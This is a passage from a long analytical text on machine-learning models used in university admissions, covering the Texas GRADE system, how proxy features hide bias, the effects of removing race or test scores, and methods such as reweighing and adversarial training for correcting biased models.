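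The reductions in 2013 were much larger. Waters and Miikkulainen report that full reviews fell 71%, from 2.06 per applicant in 2011 to 0.62. They estimated that reviewing took 145 hours, 74% less than the 549 hours under the old system. These figures leave out 150 full reviews that committee members did against the chair's instructions. Waters and Miikkulainen call those reviews unnecessary, and they didn't change the outcome. If they are included, reviews fell by about 58% and hours by roughly 65%.

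### What a weight of zero means

In an experiment separate from the working system, Waters and Miikkulainen also gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. The model gave all three zero weight, and the researchers concluded that the department's admissions decisions "are based on academic merit". Any university could easily run the same test, but the inference has two weaknesses.

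The penalty used in training could have hidden a real, moderate effect of gender. For a yes/no feature such as "female", the weight stays at exactly zero as long as the number of women the committee admitted differs by no more than λ from the number the rest of the model predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of the past applicants were women, that the other features predict 45 admissions among them, and that the committee admitted 37. With a λ of 10, the shortfall of eight is too small to move the weight from zero, so the model would show no effect of gender even though the committee admitted 18% fewer women than the other features predicted. Waters and Miikkulainen do not report their λ.

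The more serious weakness is that other features can act as proxies for national origin, sex or race. If the committee had marked down applicants from a particular country, every university there would have a poor record, and the college feature would account for the whole penalty. Adding national origin would then barely improve the predictions, so it would get zero weight. The model could also use residency status as a proxy. Critics in 2020 made the same argument about women's colleges and historically Black universities, whose names can signal an applicant's sex or race. The objection also applies to the prediction of 45 women in the example above, which would already be too low if the committee had undervalued the colleges those women came from.

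A study of another department suggests that the importance of personal traits in a model depends heavily on which other features it has. Prakash and Seyam (2025), in *Can AI Transform Graduate Computer Science Admissions?*, analysed 9,315 applications to the master's and PhD programmes of a competitive US computer science department from 2014 to 2024. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, ranked age, citizenship, birth nation and race among its most important features. The apparent contradiction with the Texas result may come from the data, which had no college names or letters, only test scores, grade averages and personal details. Birth nation may have stood in for the missing college, just as GRADE's college feature could stand in for nationality. Prakash and Seyam doubt that reviewers used these traits, and suggest that the pattern may reflect who applied.

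Recommendation letters can differ by the applicant's sex and nationality. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,868 letters for master's applicants in computer science and data science at Fordham University in New York. Raters who scored the letters by hand found those for women 11% more positive and 7% more specific than those for men. Letters for Indian applicants were more positive than letters for Americans and about a quarter longer. *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (Schumann, Counts and colleagues, 2017), based on an earlier project at one of the largest US computer science graduate programmes, found a difference in the other direction, with letters for women and minority applicants containing fewer words about work. Neither study shows which applicants the Texas letters favoured, but both make it likely that the 50 letter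 features contained some information about applicants' sex or background.

The committee may nevertheless have been fair about gender. Kalhor, Zeraati and Bahrak (2023), in *Diversity dilemmas*, studied about 14,000 graduate students at the top 25 North American computer science programmes and found bias by nationality, but not by gender, in admission to research groups. Their data cover only students who got in, so, like St George's diverse intake, they are weak evidence about selection. Still, the findings suggest that, of GRADE's three zeros, the one for national origin is the most doubtful.

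Waters and Miikkulainen could have first checked their own data by training another model to guess each applicant's sex, ethnicity and national origin from the 58 features GRADE used. If it guessed no better than chance, proxies could not explain the zeros. If it guessed well, which seems almost certain for national origin, the zeros would reveal very little.

Only a test of the committee itself would settle whether its decisions rested on merit. Reviewers would score copies of real files that differed only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity, without knowing that it was an experiment. National origin is harder to isolate, because changing the country usually means changing the college too. It would be best tested with applicants who have American degrees, since their citizenship can be changed while everything else stays the same. Testing GRADE would require a separate comparison.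 Readers who hadn't seen its scores would choose whom to admit, and researchers would then compare the share of those applicants from each group that the program had put in the bottom pile.

### Four minutes a file

Waters and Miikkulainen relied on human review as the safeguard. They told committee members what the model could not take into account: publications, awards, the standing of the letter writers, letters the program could not read, and "unusual home institutions". The list was sensible, and its mention of unusual institutions could have helped the able applicant described earlier. Reviewers who agreed with GRADE's score did not have to enter their own, but those who disagreed had to read the full file and score it.

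A check took about four minutes, a fifth of the time of a full review. A committee member who disagreed with the program spent another 20 minutes on average, with about 45 more low-scored files in the queue. The reviewer had also just seen the score and a list of the applicant's two weakest points. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told the news site Inside Higher Ed in 2020 that learning of a low score "will inevitably bias the way you look at" a file.

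Some reviewers disagreed with GRADE. At most 362 of the 440 files in the top and bottom groups can have gone through on a check alone, so at least 78 got a full reading. The paper does not give separate figures for the two groups. When reviewers disagreed with the program, it had usually scored the applicant too low. The largest gaps were among the files it scored lowest, where it gave scores between 1 and 2 and reviewers gave scores between 2 and 4. Waters and Miikkulainen suspected that publications explained some of these cases. They added that the committee still rejected many of these applicants, which is plausible because even a score of 3.5 was only average.

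This comparison misses the files that GRADE underrated without a reviewer noticing. When a reviewer checked a file and agreed with GRADE, the analysis recorded the human score as equal to GRADE's, so hurried and considered agreement look the same. Waters and Miikkulainen report that the program came within 0.2 points of the human score on 40% of files, while two humans agreed that closely on 50.3%. The 40% probably excludes files that got only a check, because there may have been as many as 362 and each counted as perfect agreement.

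The bottom group was also larger than GRADE's accuracy justified. GRADE could identify about half of the 496 rejected applicants, or about 250 people, with almost no errors, but the bottom group contained 413. More than 150 of the files that got a quick check therefore came from a range where the model was known to make mistakes.

A check like this can catch things the program had no data on. It is much less useful against bias the program learned from the committee, because the reviewers belonged to the same department, and a reviewer who shares the department's view of a little-known college will find a low score reasonable. Two changes would have strengthened the check with little extra work. Reviewers could have written down their own score before seeing GRADE's, and the department could have fully read a random sample of low-scored files each year. At 20 minutes each, 40 files would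 have taken about 13 hours.

Schumann and colleagues proposed a different way to save time. In their system, a person first gives every applicant one ordinary review. An algorithm then looks for applicants whose place in the final group could still change, given how uncertain their estimated quality is, and sends the most uncertain one for another review or an interview. In a simulation on one year's files from the large programme they studied, the system used 1.17 reviews or interviews per applicant, compared with the department's own figure of about 1.21 reviews. The algorithm also chose a group with a higher total quality score, but the scores came from a classifier trained on the department's earlier decisions, so the simulation could not show whether the algorithm would have found people the department habitually overlooked. The system needs nearly twice as many readings as GRADE did,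 and every applicant's first reading is an ordinary review rather than a four-minute check.

### The end of GRADE

The department used GRADE for seven years with almost no public attention, while applications grew to more than 1,200 a year. On 30 November 2020 Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics at the University of California, Irvine, criticised it on Twitter. The next day, while Waters and Miikkulainen were giving a scheduled talk on the system to Maryland's physicists, the Texas department tweeted that it had stopped using GRADE, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020).

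Musthafa objected that departments ask for letters and personal statements so that people with weaker grades can make their case, and that GRADE "throws that out completely". GRADE did ignore the statements, but the objection is only half right about the letters, because the model reduced them to word patterns and gave some of those patterns considerable weight. Manish Raghavan, who was researching algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody seemed to have checked how scores differed between demographic groups. Rolston told the speakers that they had built in "whatever bias your committee had in 2013" and used it ever since.

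Miikkulainen replied that GRADE was meant to reproduce the committee's decisions and that, as far as he could measure, it had added no bias to them. He cited the zero weights, and told The Register that in 2013 bias was not yet a mainstream topic in AI and few techniques existed for measuring it. That was a fair description of machine learning at the time, but comparing average scores between groups takes no special technique, and the Commission for Racial Equality had recommended comparing applicants with entrants by race 25 years earlier, after the St George's case. His claim that GRADE added no bias is hard to verify, because after 2012 the department had no parallel set of decisions made without it.

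The university gave two different reasons for dropping GRADE. The department tweeted that it was "aware of the potential to encode bias" in systems like GRADE and had phased it out for that reason. The Graduate School later blamed changes in the data and software that had made the program "increasingly difficult to maintain", in a statement that the radio programme Texas Standard published in full. It dated the decision to early 2020, months before Musthafa's criticism, so the public row cannot have caused it. Maintenance is a believable reason for retiring software that a student had written eight years earlier. The two statements are compatible, and concern about bias may also have played a part, but the Graduate School did not mention it.

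The Graduate School also said that the department had never used GRADE to make decisions, because at least one faculty member looked at each application at every stage. In 2013, though, as many as 362 applicants had no score from a human reader, and the committee ranked those applicants by GRADE's score.

The university declined to tell The Register whether applicants had known that an algorithm scored them, or whether it had kept their data to retrain the algorithm. If the department never retrained GRADE, applicants in 2019 were scored on a committee's preferences from 2009 to 2012. If it did, the new training data included rejections that GRADE had helped cause, and the record of a college with no admissions by 2012 would have worsened with each of its applicants that GRADE placed in the bottom pile.

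## Models trained on undergraduate admissions files

GRADE was trained on fewer than 1,500 applications to one department. Undergraduate admissions offices hold much larger archives. When the pandemic closed test centres in 2020, many American colleges made SAT and ACT scores optional. Selective colleges that had used the scores to decide which files to read first needed another way to sort applications, which gave them a new reason to use their archives.

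### Replacing the SAT

The university in the 2023 study by Lee and colleagues had sorted applications into top, middle and bottom pools, mostly by test score. Staff read every file but started with the top pool. The researchers trained a model to replace this sorting, using 80% of the applications from the 2019–20 cycle. They used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. To imitate a year without compulsory tests, they left out SAT and ACT scores. They gave the model each applicant's race, sex, family income and parents' education, but no transcripts, recommendation letters or answers to the university's own essay questions.

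The researchers used the other 20% of the applications, 2,650, as the test set. The university had admitted 309 of these applicants. The SAT method put 1,509 of the 2,650 in its top pool, so the researchers took the 1,509 with the highest predicted chance of admission and compared the two pools. They also tested a version of the model without race, sex, income and similar personal details. In the table, "minority" means the groups that US colleges call underrepresented minorities, chiefly Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants. Legacy applicants are relatives of alumni, usually their children.

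| | Admitted students found | Minority | Women | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,650 applicants | – | 14.6% | 29.2% | 3.0% |
| SAT top pool | 82.5% | 8.7% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Model's top pool | 91.9% | 22.9% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| Model without personal details | 87.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Admitted class | 100% | 26.9% | 45.3% | 9.1% |

The model's top pool included 284 of the 309 admitted students, 29 more than the SAT pool, and its make-up was closer to the admitted class on all three counts. The pool percentages understate how differently the two methods treated minority applicants, because the top pool was so large that minority applicants would have made up only 25.6% of it even if all of them had been included. The model's 22.9% means that it put about 89% of minority applicants in the top pool, compared with 51% of everyone else. The SAT method put in 34% of minority applicants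 and 61% of the others. Admissions officers had evidently been overriding the SAT order, and the model learned to do the same.

Closer agreement with the officers is an improvement only if they chose well. Franglen's program at St George's had also matched its selectors closely. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask universities to check that past decisions are suitable to learn from. They compared the pools on only three groups, leaving out first-generation, low-income and international applicants, as well as individual ethnic groups. *Quantifying Holistic Review* (2025) therefore goes further than the evidence when it describes a model of this kind as improving fairness across ethnicities, since the evidence shows closer agreement with one class.

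The model's probabilities were also well calibrated. When the researchers sorted applicants into ten pools, the predicted admission rate in each pool was close to the real one, for women and minority applicants as well as overall. But the predicted chances of admitted students were spread across almost the whole range. The model could identify most applicants who had little chance, but it was much worse at predicting how officers chose among the rest, possibly because letters and transcripts weighed heavily at that point.

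### A written rule, learned badly

Past admissions decisions at a School of Science in Indianapolis followed something close to a formula. Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, studied about 19,500 people who applied to a large urban university between autumn 2017 and spring 2023. The label was whether the School of Science admitted the applicant directly. Under the old policy, which covered about 11,600 of them, direct admission required a grade average of at least 3.0 and an SAT score of at least 1080. From spring 2021 applicants could withhold their scores, and those who did needed a 3.3 average and evidence that they were ready for university mathematics.

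The researchers trained a linear support vector machine, which finds the straight boundary that best separates admitted from rejected applicants. Its inputs included grades, test scores, sex, race, state residency and first-generation status. They built one model for the test-required years, one for the test-optional years, and one for all six years with test scores deleted. The three predicted 88%, 89% and 80% of decisions correctly, and overall accuracy differed little between groups. Van Busum and Fang then compared the groups on each of the two kinds of error and counted any gap above five percentage points as bias. The table gives the true positive rate, here the share of directly admitted students whom the model would also have admitted, averaged over 500 random splits of the data.

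| Model | First-generation | Others | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-required years | 85.2% | 91.6% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| Test-optional years | 94.2% | 95.4% | 93.5% | 96.4% |
| All years, scores deleted | 80.6% | 90.5% | 83.5% | 91.5% |

With scores deleted, the model wrongly rejected 19% of the first-generation students whom the school had admitted, twice the rate for other students. Among applicants the school had not admitted, it would have admitted 37% of the white ones and 28% of the others. Sex made less difference. The only gap between men and women above the threshold was also in this model, which wrongly admitted 34.5% of women and 28.9% of men.

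The published thresholds do not mention race or parents' education, so prejudiced selectors are an unlikely source of these gaps. Van Busum and Fang say they measured the models' errors, not the fairness of the school's policy. The gaps probably arise partly because the rule sets two separate minimums, 3.0 for grades and 1080 for test scores, while the models draw a single straight boundary. A very high score can therefore make up for grades that the rule would reject, and groups whose grades and scores are distributed differently will be misclassified at different rates. The models could also use personal traits to fill in for missing information. In the test-required model, scrambling the column for "female" reduced accuracy nearly as much as scrambling grades. A method that can learn two separate cut-offs, such as a decision tree, might have produced smaller gaps, but the researchers tried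 only one method.

The gaps were largest in the model that lacked the test scores the school had used, and smallest in the years when applicants could withhold their scores. Removing a feature from a model therefore has a different effect from removing it from the admissions decision. If test scores decided thousands of past cases and the model cannot use them, its predictions have to rely on whatever correlates with them, including race and family background. The test-optional figures also have limitations, because they cover two and a half years of the pandemic and its aftermath, and some of those applicants submitted scores that were left out of the model.

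### What a test score adds

Van Busum and Fang also applied both sets of thresholds to the same test-required applicants. Under the test-optional grade requirement, the share of women among those who qualified rose from 61% to 68%, the share of non-white applicants from 33% to 39%, and the share of first-generation applicants from 18% to 24%. The comparison leaves out the mathematics requirement and assumes that the same people would have applied.

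A school that drops the test also loses information, and it may lose more about some applicants than others. In the mathematical model in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020), two groups have the same spread of ability, but the school sees only noisy signs of it, such as grades and letters. These are noisier for the disadvantaged group, perhaps because the school doesn't know their teachers. A careful school can correct for signs that are too low on average, but it can't correct for noise, so it has to treat a brilliant applicant with unreliable grades and letters as probably closer to average.

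An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ability has a variance of 1, the noise in the ordinary application has a variance of 0.5 for group A and 2 for group B, and the school admits anyone whose estimated ability is at least 1.2 above the mean. The school's best estimates have a variance of 1/(1 + noise), which is 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B, so it admits 7.1% of A and 1.9% of B. If the school adds a test with a noise variance of 0.5 for everyone, the combined noise falls to 0.25 for A and 0.4 for B, and it admits 9.0% of A and 7.8% of B. The test raises B's admission rate far more, even though the school still estimates ability more accurately for A.

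If some members of group B cannot afford or reach the test, requiring it stops them from applying. In this example, the requirement would leave B worse off only if fewer than about a quarter of its members could sit the test, but that threshold would be very different with other numbers. In simulations based on data from the University of Texas at Austin, Garg and colleagues found realistic cases in which dropping the test improved every measure and others in which it worsened every one. They cite a finding that for every ten poor American students who score as ready for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither.

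Adding test scores to the model that Lee and colleagues built raised the share of admitted students it identified from 91.9% to 92.6% and lowered the minority share of the top pool from 22.9% to 20.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. The model already used Advanced Placement results, optional subject tests and race, which probably provided much of the same information.

### Taking race out

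In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, so models like this one could no longer use race. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect at the same university in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*. They trained a model on 44,293 regular-round applications from three years, used it to rank the 15,540 from 2022–23, and treated the highest-ranked 20% as the top pool. They then retrained the model without the 12 columns that described race.

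When race was removed, the minority share of the top pool fell from 53% to 20%. Since 16% of applicants came from minorities, the original model had put about 65% of them in the top pool, compared with 11% of everyone else. Without race, the figures were about 25% and 19%. Deleting the applicant's intended subject changed almost nothing, so the drop was not just the effect of removing a column. The researchers also deleted 29 columns recording traits that applicants cannot control, including sex, parents' education and type of school. First-generation applicants, who made up 19.5% of all applicants, then fell from 27% to 11% of the top pool, and low-income applicants fell from 31% to 16%. Deleting these columns removed most of the weight the admissions office had given to disadvantage.

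The title's second claim, that merit did not improve, depends on how one measures it. The university had admitted or wait-listed 47% of the top pool when the model used race and 49% when it did not, but it made those decisions under the old policy. Among applicants who submitted test scores, the average score in the top pool rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly from 1480 to 1490 on the SAT. Lee, Harvey and colleagues call this increase small, and it is for the pool as a whole, but at least a third of the places went to different applicants. If exactly a third did, and the newcomers were as likely to submit scores as the people they replaced, the newcomers scored about 2.4 percentile points higher on average, or some 30 SAT points on the researchers' scale. Someone who cares most about test scores would see that as an improvement, though a modest one among applicants who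 nearly all did very well.

Luck affected applicants' rankings more than either side of the affirmative action debate tends to acknowledge. The researchers trained each version of the model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same data. The top pool held 20% of applicants, but with race included, only 9% of all applicants landed in it in nearly every run. More than half of the applicants in any single top pool were therefore there partly because of which resample the model was trained on. Without race, the share who landed in the top pool in nearly every run fell to 5%, and the share whose result varied from run to run rose from 31% to 42%.

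A model may do better with race even when it isn't copying past selectors. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports a simulation in which algorithms were trained to predict college grades. With the share of admitted students averaging below 2.75 held at 14%, a race-blind algorithm admitted a class that was 7% Black, and one that used race admitted a class that was 19% Black. The race-blind algorithm had ranked some Black students among the most likely to struggle when they were among the least likely, apparently because the same school record predicted different college results for different groups. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) reports that removing race, ethnicity and sex from a hiring algorithm cut the Black and Hispanic share of those selected from 24% to 14%, which was still higher than the 10% among those human recruiters chose.

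All these results come from editing a model while holding everything else fixed, but universities that lose the right to consider race also change how they admit students. California banned affirmative action at its public universities in 1998, and in 2006 UCLA redesigned its admissions process under pressure over its low minority enrolment. In *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, Zitzewitz (2025) found that the new process raised the minority share of admitted students by about three percentage points without using race. Most of the change happened within each racial group, as decisions shifted towards applicants who resembled minority applicants in other ways. A model trained on UCLA's later files would learn that shift too, and an auditor would find no race column in its inputs.

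Such workarounds usually recover only part of the loss. *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025) summarises studies in which state bans reduced minority shares at elite universities but had little effect on the total number of minority students in higher education. *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) follows University of California applicants from 1994 to 2002 and finds that the ban pushed minority applicants into lower-quality colleges and that fewer of them earned degrees. The drop was largest among applicants with weaker qualifications, whom critics of affirmative action had expected to benefit from a less demanding college.

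### Decisions that depend on who else applied

A model scores each applicant alone, but a university with a fixed number of places has to compare them. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) explains how this limits what a model can reproduce. When a full university admits one more strong applicant, somebody else loses a place. If it admits strictly by grade average, that person is always the lowest-ranked of those admitted, so a model can copy the process by ranking everyone and setting a cutoff. If it fills half its places by English marks and half by mathematics marks, who loses a place depends on which subject the new applicant is good at, and no single score can reproduce that.

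When a selector wants a balanced group, one new application can change the decisions on several other applicants. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a music director wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but is short of cellists, so the remaining places go to bassists. When one more cellist applies, the director accepts the cellist and a previously rejected violinist, and two bassists lose their places. Dong and colleagues prove that a model that ranks applicants by score can represent a selection process only if the process amounts to one fixed ranking.

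The researchers tested the idea on 199 New York City high school programmes, which publish their admission rules. They could simulate these rules exactly, so they held them constant and changed only the applicants. They trained a model for each programme on the 2021 applicants and tested it on pools with a growing proportion of applicants from 2022. Accuracy barely fell for programmes that used one ranked list. It fell further for those that admitted pupils from separate queues, for example by grade band or for places reserved for disadvantaged pupils. It fell even for the 2021 pupils whose results the model had trained on, because the 2022 applicants changed which of them would have got in.

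A college that builds a class by discussion has no published rules to simulate, and its decisions probably depend on the rest of the pool at least as much as those of a university that has such rules. A rejection in an old file may therefore mean only that too many similar people applied that year, just as GRADE marked down applicants in artificial intelligence because the department already had plenty of good ones. This can bias a model for or against a group even if nobody was prejudiced. If a university took nearly every strong applicant from a certain region in a year when few applied, its model will overrate applicants from there when their numbers double. If unusually many applied from the region in the training year, the model will keep penalising them after the numbers fall. Retraining every year would shorten the lag but not remove it.

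In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used data from the same university as the earlier studies. They trained two models with the same method, one on the 2020–21 cycle and the other on that cycle and the one before. The models were almost equally accurate, yet they put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Changes in the applicant pool may explain part of this difference. In the 2021–22 regular round, the researchers randomly chose which model's score officers saw on each of 19,545 applications.

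Showing the higher score made little difference. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, those whose file showed the higher score were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in, a difference that chance could easily produce. The data rule out an effect much above one point. This weakens the expectation of Lee, Harvey and colleagues that the ranking would affect admissions because places may run out before officers reach the later files. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one point would still raise their chances by about a quarter. More importantly for inherited bias, every file carried a score, and both models had learned from the same office's decisions. The experiment therefore tested whether the differences between the models mattered, and could not detect the effect of any bias they shared.

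### Which way the records lean

To assess inherited bias, a university needs to know whom its past decisions favoured, and researchers disagree about that. The 2023 data from Lee and colleagues offer support for both sides. Their percentages imply that, in the test group, the university admitted about 35% of legacy applicants, 21% of minority applicants and 18% of women, compared with 12% of all applicants. These figures don't account for grades, and legacy applicants may have applied more often in the early round, when the admission rate was three times as high.

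Some research has found that selective colleges favour the wealthy and well connected. Two of the largest studies, both from 2023, are by Chetty, Deming and Friedman and by Grossman and colleagues. As Lee, Harvey and colleagues summarise them, children from the richest 1% of American families were more likely to get into the most prestigious private colleges, mostly because of recruited athletes, legacy preferences and ratings for activities outside class. Asian applicants were less likely to get into selective colleges than white applicants with similar scores, grades and activities, partly because of legacy preferences and geography. Interviews and observation at Oxford also suggested that unconscious bias there favoured white men from professional families. The income findings concern a small number of colleges and a very small number of families, so they are weak evidence about ordinary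 state universities.

*Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (Puelz, 2026) describes the opposite case at a public medical school. It analysed 11,242 applications to Texas Tech for 2021 and 2022, of which about 5.4% succeeded. White applicants had the highest raw admission rate, at 6.5%, while the rate for Black applicants was only 3.0%. Black and Hispanic applicants also had lower grades and lower scores on the MCAT, the medical school entrance test. Among applicants with similar academic records, the order often reversed. In the seventh of ten academic bands, for instance, the school admitted 14.9% of Black applicants, 7.5% of white applicants and 3.3% of Asian applicants. Puelz concluded that the school preferred Black and Hispanic applicants at the expense of white and Asian ones.

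His main regression supports only part of that. It compares each group with white applicants, adjusting for MCAT score, grades, sex and a test of situational judgement. The odds of admission were 39% lower for Asian applicants, a clear result. They were 35% higher for Black applicants and 21% higher for Hispanic applicants, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no difference. The evidence is stronger when Black and Hispanic applicants are compared with Asian applicants. Their odds were about twice as high, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The 14.9% in the seventh band is seven people out of 47.

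Puelz also estimated how admissions would change if the race terms were removed from his model and the number of places stayed at 518. Asian applicants would gain 55 places, while white applicants would lose 22, Hispanic applicants 20 and Black applicants nine. The loss for white applicants is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the preferences had taken places from them. By these estimates, the school's decisions disadvantaged Asian applicants most and gave white applicants more additional places than any other group.

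The larger limitation is that Puelz had no interview scores, letters, essays, clinical experience or home addresses. He writes that unequal admission rates at the same academic level mean selection either on race or on variables he could not measure, but he leaves the second possibility out of his conclusion. A school that gave credit for wanting to practise in a town without a doctor, for example, might produce some of the same gaps. The missing information could equally hide a larger racial preference, if white and Asian applicants were stronger on the variables he could not measure.

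Even so, his finding is not an oddity. At the university that Lee, Harvey and colleagues studied, minority students made up 16% of applicants in the 2022–23 regular round and 51% of those admitted, so their raw admission rate was roughly five times everyone else's. The university could still legally consider race then, and its model learned a preference of that size.

Both accounts can be right about the same files. Grossman and colleagues and Puelz both find that Asian applicants were at a disadvantage, though they disagree about which group was favoured. The same set of decisions can also favour both minorities and wealth. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) analyses a simplified admissions process in which applicants from the same region are equally well prepared whatever their race, and minority applicants get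 a bonus. In that model, the bonus helps minority applicants from rich regions most and leaves those from poor regions relatively worse off.

A tool trained on past decisions that favored minority and legacy applicants would learn both preferences, and deleting race would remove only the first. When Lee and colleagues took race, sex, income and similar details out of their model, the share of minority applicants who reached the top pool fell from about 89% to 57%. The deleted details did not include legacy status, and about 95% of legacy applicants reached the top pool both before and after the deletion.

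## Attempts to correct a biased model

Deleting a column does not remove bias in the other columns. Researchers have also tried correcting the past cases, the training and the way the finished scores are used. The results on student data range from almost no effect to nearly equal selection rates.

### Reweighing past decisions

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, corrects the data before training. It keeps every past case and every label but changes how much each case counts. The weight of a case is

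P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group, outcome).

The numerator is the expected share of cases with that group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share.

If selectors admitted 180 of the 600 group A applicants in the earlier invented example and 60 of the 400 in group B, they admitted 24% overall. If admission were unrelated to group, they would have admitted 24% of each group, or 144 people from A and 96 from B.

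| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, admitted | 180 | 144 | 0.80 |
| A, rejected | 420 | 456 | 1.09 |
| B, admitted | 60 | 96 | 1.60 |
| B, rejected | 340 | 304 | 0.89 |

During training, the program multiplies its error on each case by that case's weight, so a mistake about an admitted applicant from B counts twice as much as one about an admitted applicant from A. The weighted admission rate is 24% in both groups.

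Equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal rates in the model's predictions. Suppose that half of A had strong grades but only a quarter of B did. The selectors admitted 150 of the 300 strong applicants in A and 40 of the 100 in B. Among applicants with weaker grades, they admitted 30 of 300 in A and 20 of 300 in B. A model that uses only grades would predict an average admission chance of 28% for A and 18% for B. Reweighing barely changes those averages, because applicants with strong grades were admitted more often in both groups and the weights do little to weaken that link.

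Reweighing works much better if the model is also given each applicant's group, with the average chance of admission becoming 25% for A and 22% for B. But strong applicants from B now have a 54% chance, up from the 40% the selectors admitted, and strong applicants from A have a 42% chance, down from 50%. The correction went too far if the aim is equal treatment at equal grades, and fell slightly short if the aim is equal average chances for the two groups.

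### Corrections during and after training

One way to correct a model during training is to set a second model against it. The first model predicts the outcome, and the second, called the adversary, tries to guess from that prediction whether the applicant belongs to a particular group. Training then looks for the first model that minimises

prediction error − λ × the adversary's error,

so the first model does better when the adversary guesses badly. The number λ sets how much this counts against accuracy.

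Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2025), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tried this on applications to the computer science department at the University of California, Irvine. Their program adjusted λ after each round of training, raising it when the impact ratio was below a target and lowering it when the ratio was above. The label came from the score human readers gave each file, and the researchers corrected for low income and first-generation status. On 4,442 applications from the autumn 2021 cycle, the models' impact ratios were 0.19 to 0.32 without correction and 0.86 to 0.93 with it.

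The corrected models agreed with the readers' scores about 75% of the time. The paper gives no accuracy for the same models before correction, so the effect of the correction on accuracy is unknown. It is also unclear who gained, because an impact ratio rises if a model selects either more low-income applicants or fewer of the others. The published ratios and gaps imply that the uncorrected models selected about a third of the better-off applicants and around a tenth of the low-income ones. After correction, the implied share of better-off applicants selected was about 20% in one version and 75% in another.

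Other methods that the researchers ran on the same applications suggest a modest trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Models that were about 75% accurate had impact ratios of 0.83 to 0.93, while those with a ratio above 0.95 for low-income applicants were 70–74% accurate. The trade-off disappeared on a larger set of 26,243 applications from 2018 to 2024, where the most accurate model, at 82.5%, also had impact ratios above 0.99.

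Part of the trade-off follows from arithmetic. In the invented example, a perfect copy of the selectors would admit 180 people from A and 60 from B. A model that filled the same 240 places by admitting 24% of each group would have to reject at least 36 people whom the selectors admitted and admit at least 36 whom they rejected. That makes at least 72 disagreements in 1,000 cases, so its accuracy could not exceed 92.8%. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague cite a general proof that a model with equal selection rates must have an average error, across the two groups, of at least half the gap between their real rates. Here the gap is 15 points, so the minimum average error is 7.5%.

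These 72 changes count as errors only because the label is the selectors' decision. Some would be corrections if the selectors had undervalued group B. The same doubt applies to the Irvine accuracy figures, because the label there was the scores of readers who may have marked down low-income applicants.

A university can also leave the model unchanged and change how it uses the scores, for instance by taking the top 144 applicants from group A and the top 96 from group B. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) reports that simple selection policies could admit more people from disadvantaged groups with little loss in the quality of those accepted. This approach is the easiest to explain, but it is also the most exposed to legal challenge because the different treatment is plain to see.

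### Predicting who will graduate

A developer who distrusts past admissions decisions can train a model to predict something else, such as whether students graduated. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Inside the Black Box*, using a US government survey that followed a nationally representative sample of 15,244 students who were in tenth grade in 2002. They kept only the students who went on to a four-year college, and predicted whether they had a bachelor's degree eight years after they should have finished high school. The 27 predictors included grades, test scores, family background and the share of pupils at the student's school who received free or cheaper lunches.

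The researchers built four common kinds of model and averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data. The models were right about 77% of the time. Predicting graduation for every student would have been nearly as accurate, since roughly 70% of them graduated. The table shows the results for a random forest.

| Group | Graduated | Predicted to graduate | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to graduate |
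|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

The model exaggerated the differences between groups. The graduation rate was about eight percentage points higher for white students than for Hispanic students, but the model predicted a gap of 23 points. It wrongly predicted success far more often for white and Asian students, and it wrongly predicted failure almost twice as often for Hispanic graduates as for white ones.

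In a later summary, *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) suggest several causes. Models may generalise too much from a group's average, and college entrance exams predict performance less accurately for Black and Hispanic students. Developers also rarely have data on things that may matter more to these students, such as family support or campus atmosphere.

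The researchers then tried two corrections before training and two during it. They did not try correcting the finished scores, which they consider more controversial because doing so alters predictions the model has already made. Three of the four corrections lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

- Reweighing made little difference to the random forest, though it worked better with simpler, linear models. Gándara and colleagues conclude that too few successful Black and Hispanic students in the training data cannot be a main source of the bias. The invented example above suggests another reason. If the other predictors carry most of the gap, changing the weights does little to move a model that relies on them.
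- A method called disparate impact remover alters the values of predictors such as native language and family composition until they no longer reveal which group a student belongs to. It helped all the disadvantaged groups, Black students most, but did not produce equal rates.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction retrains the model repeatedly and shifts the weights each time. It reduced the gaps most, on all four fairness measures, without closing them.
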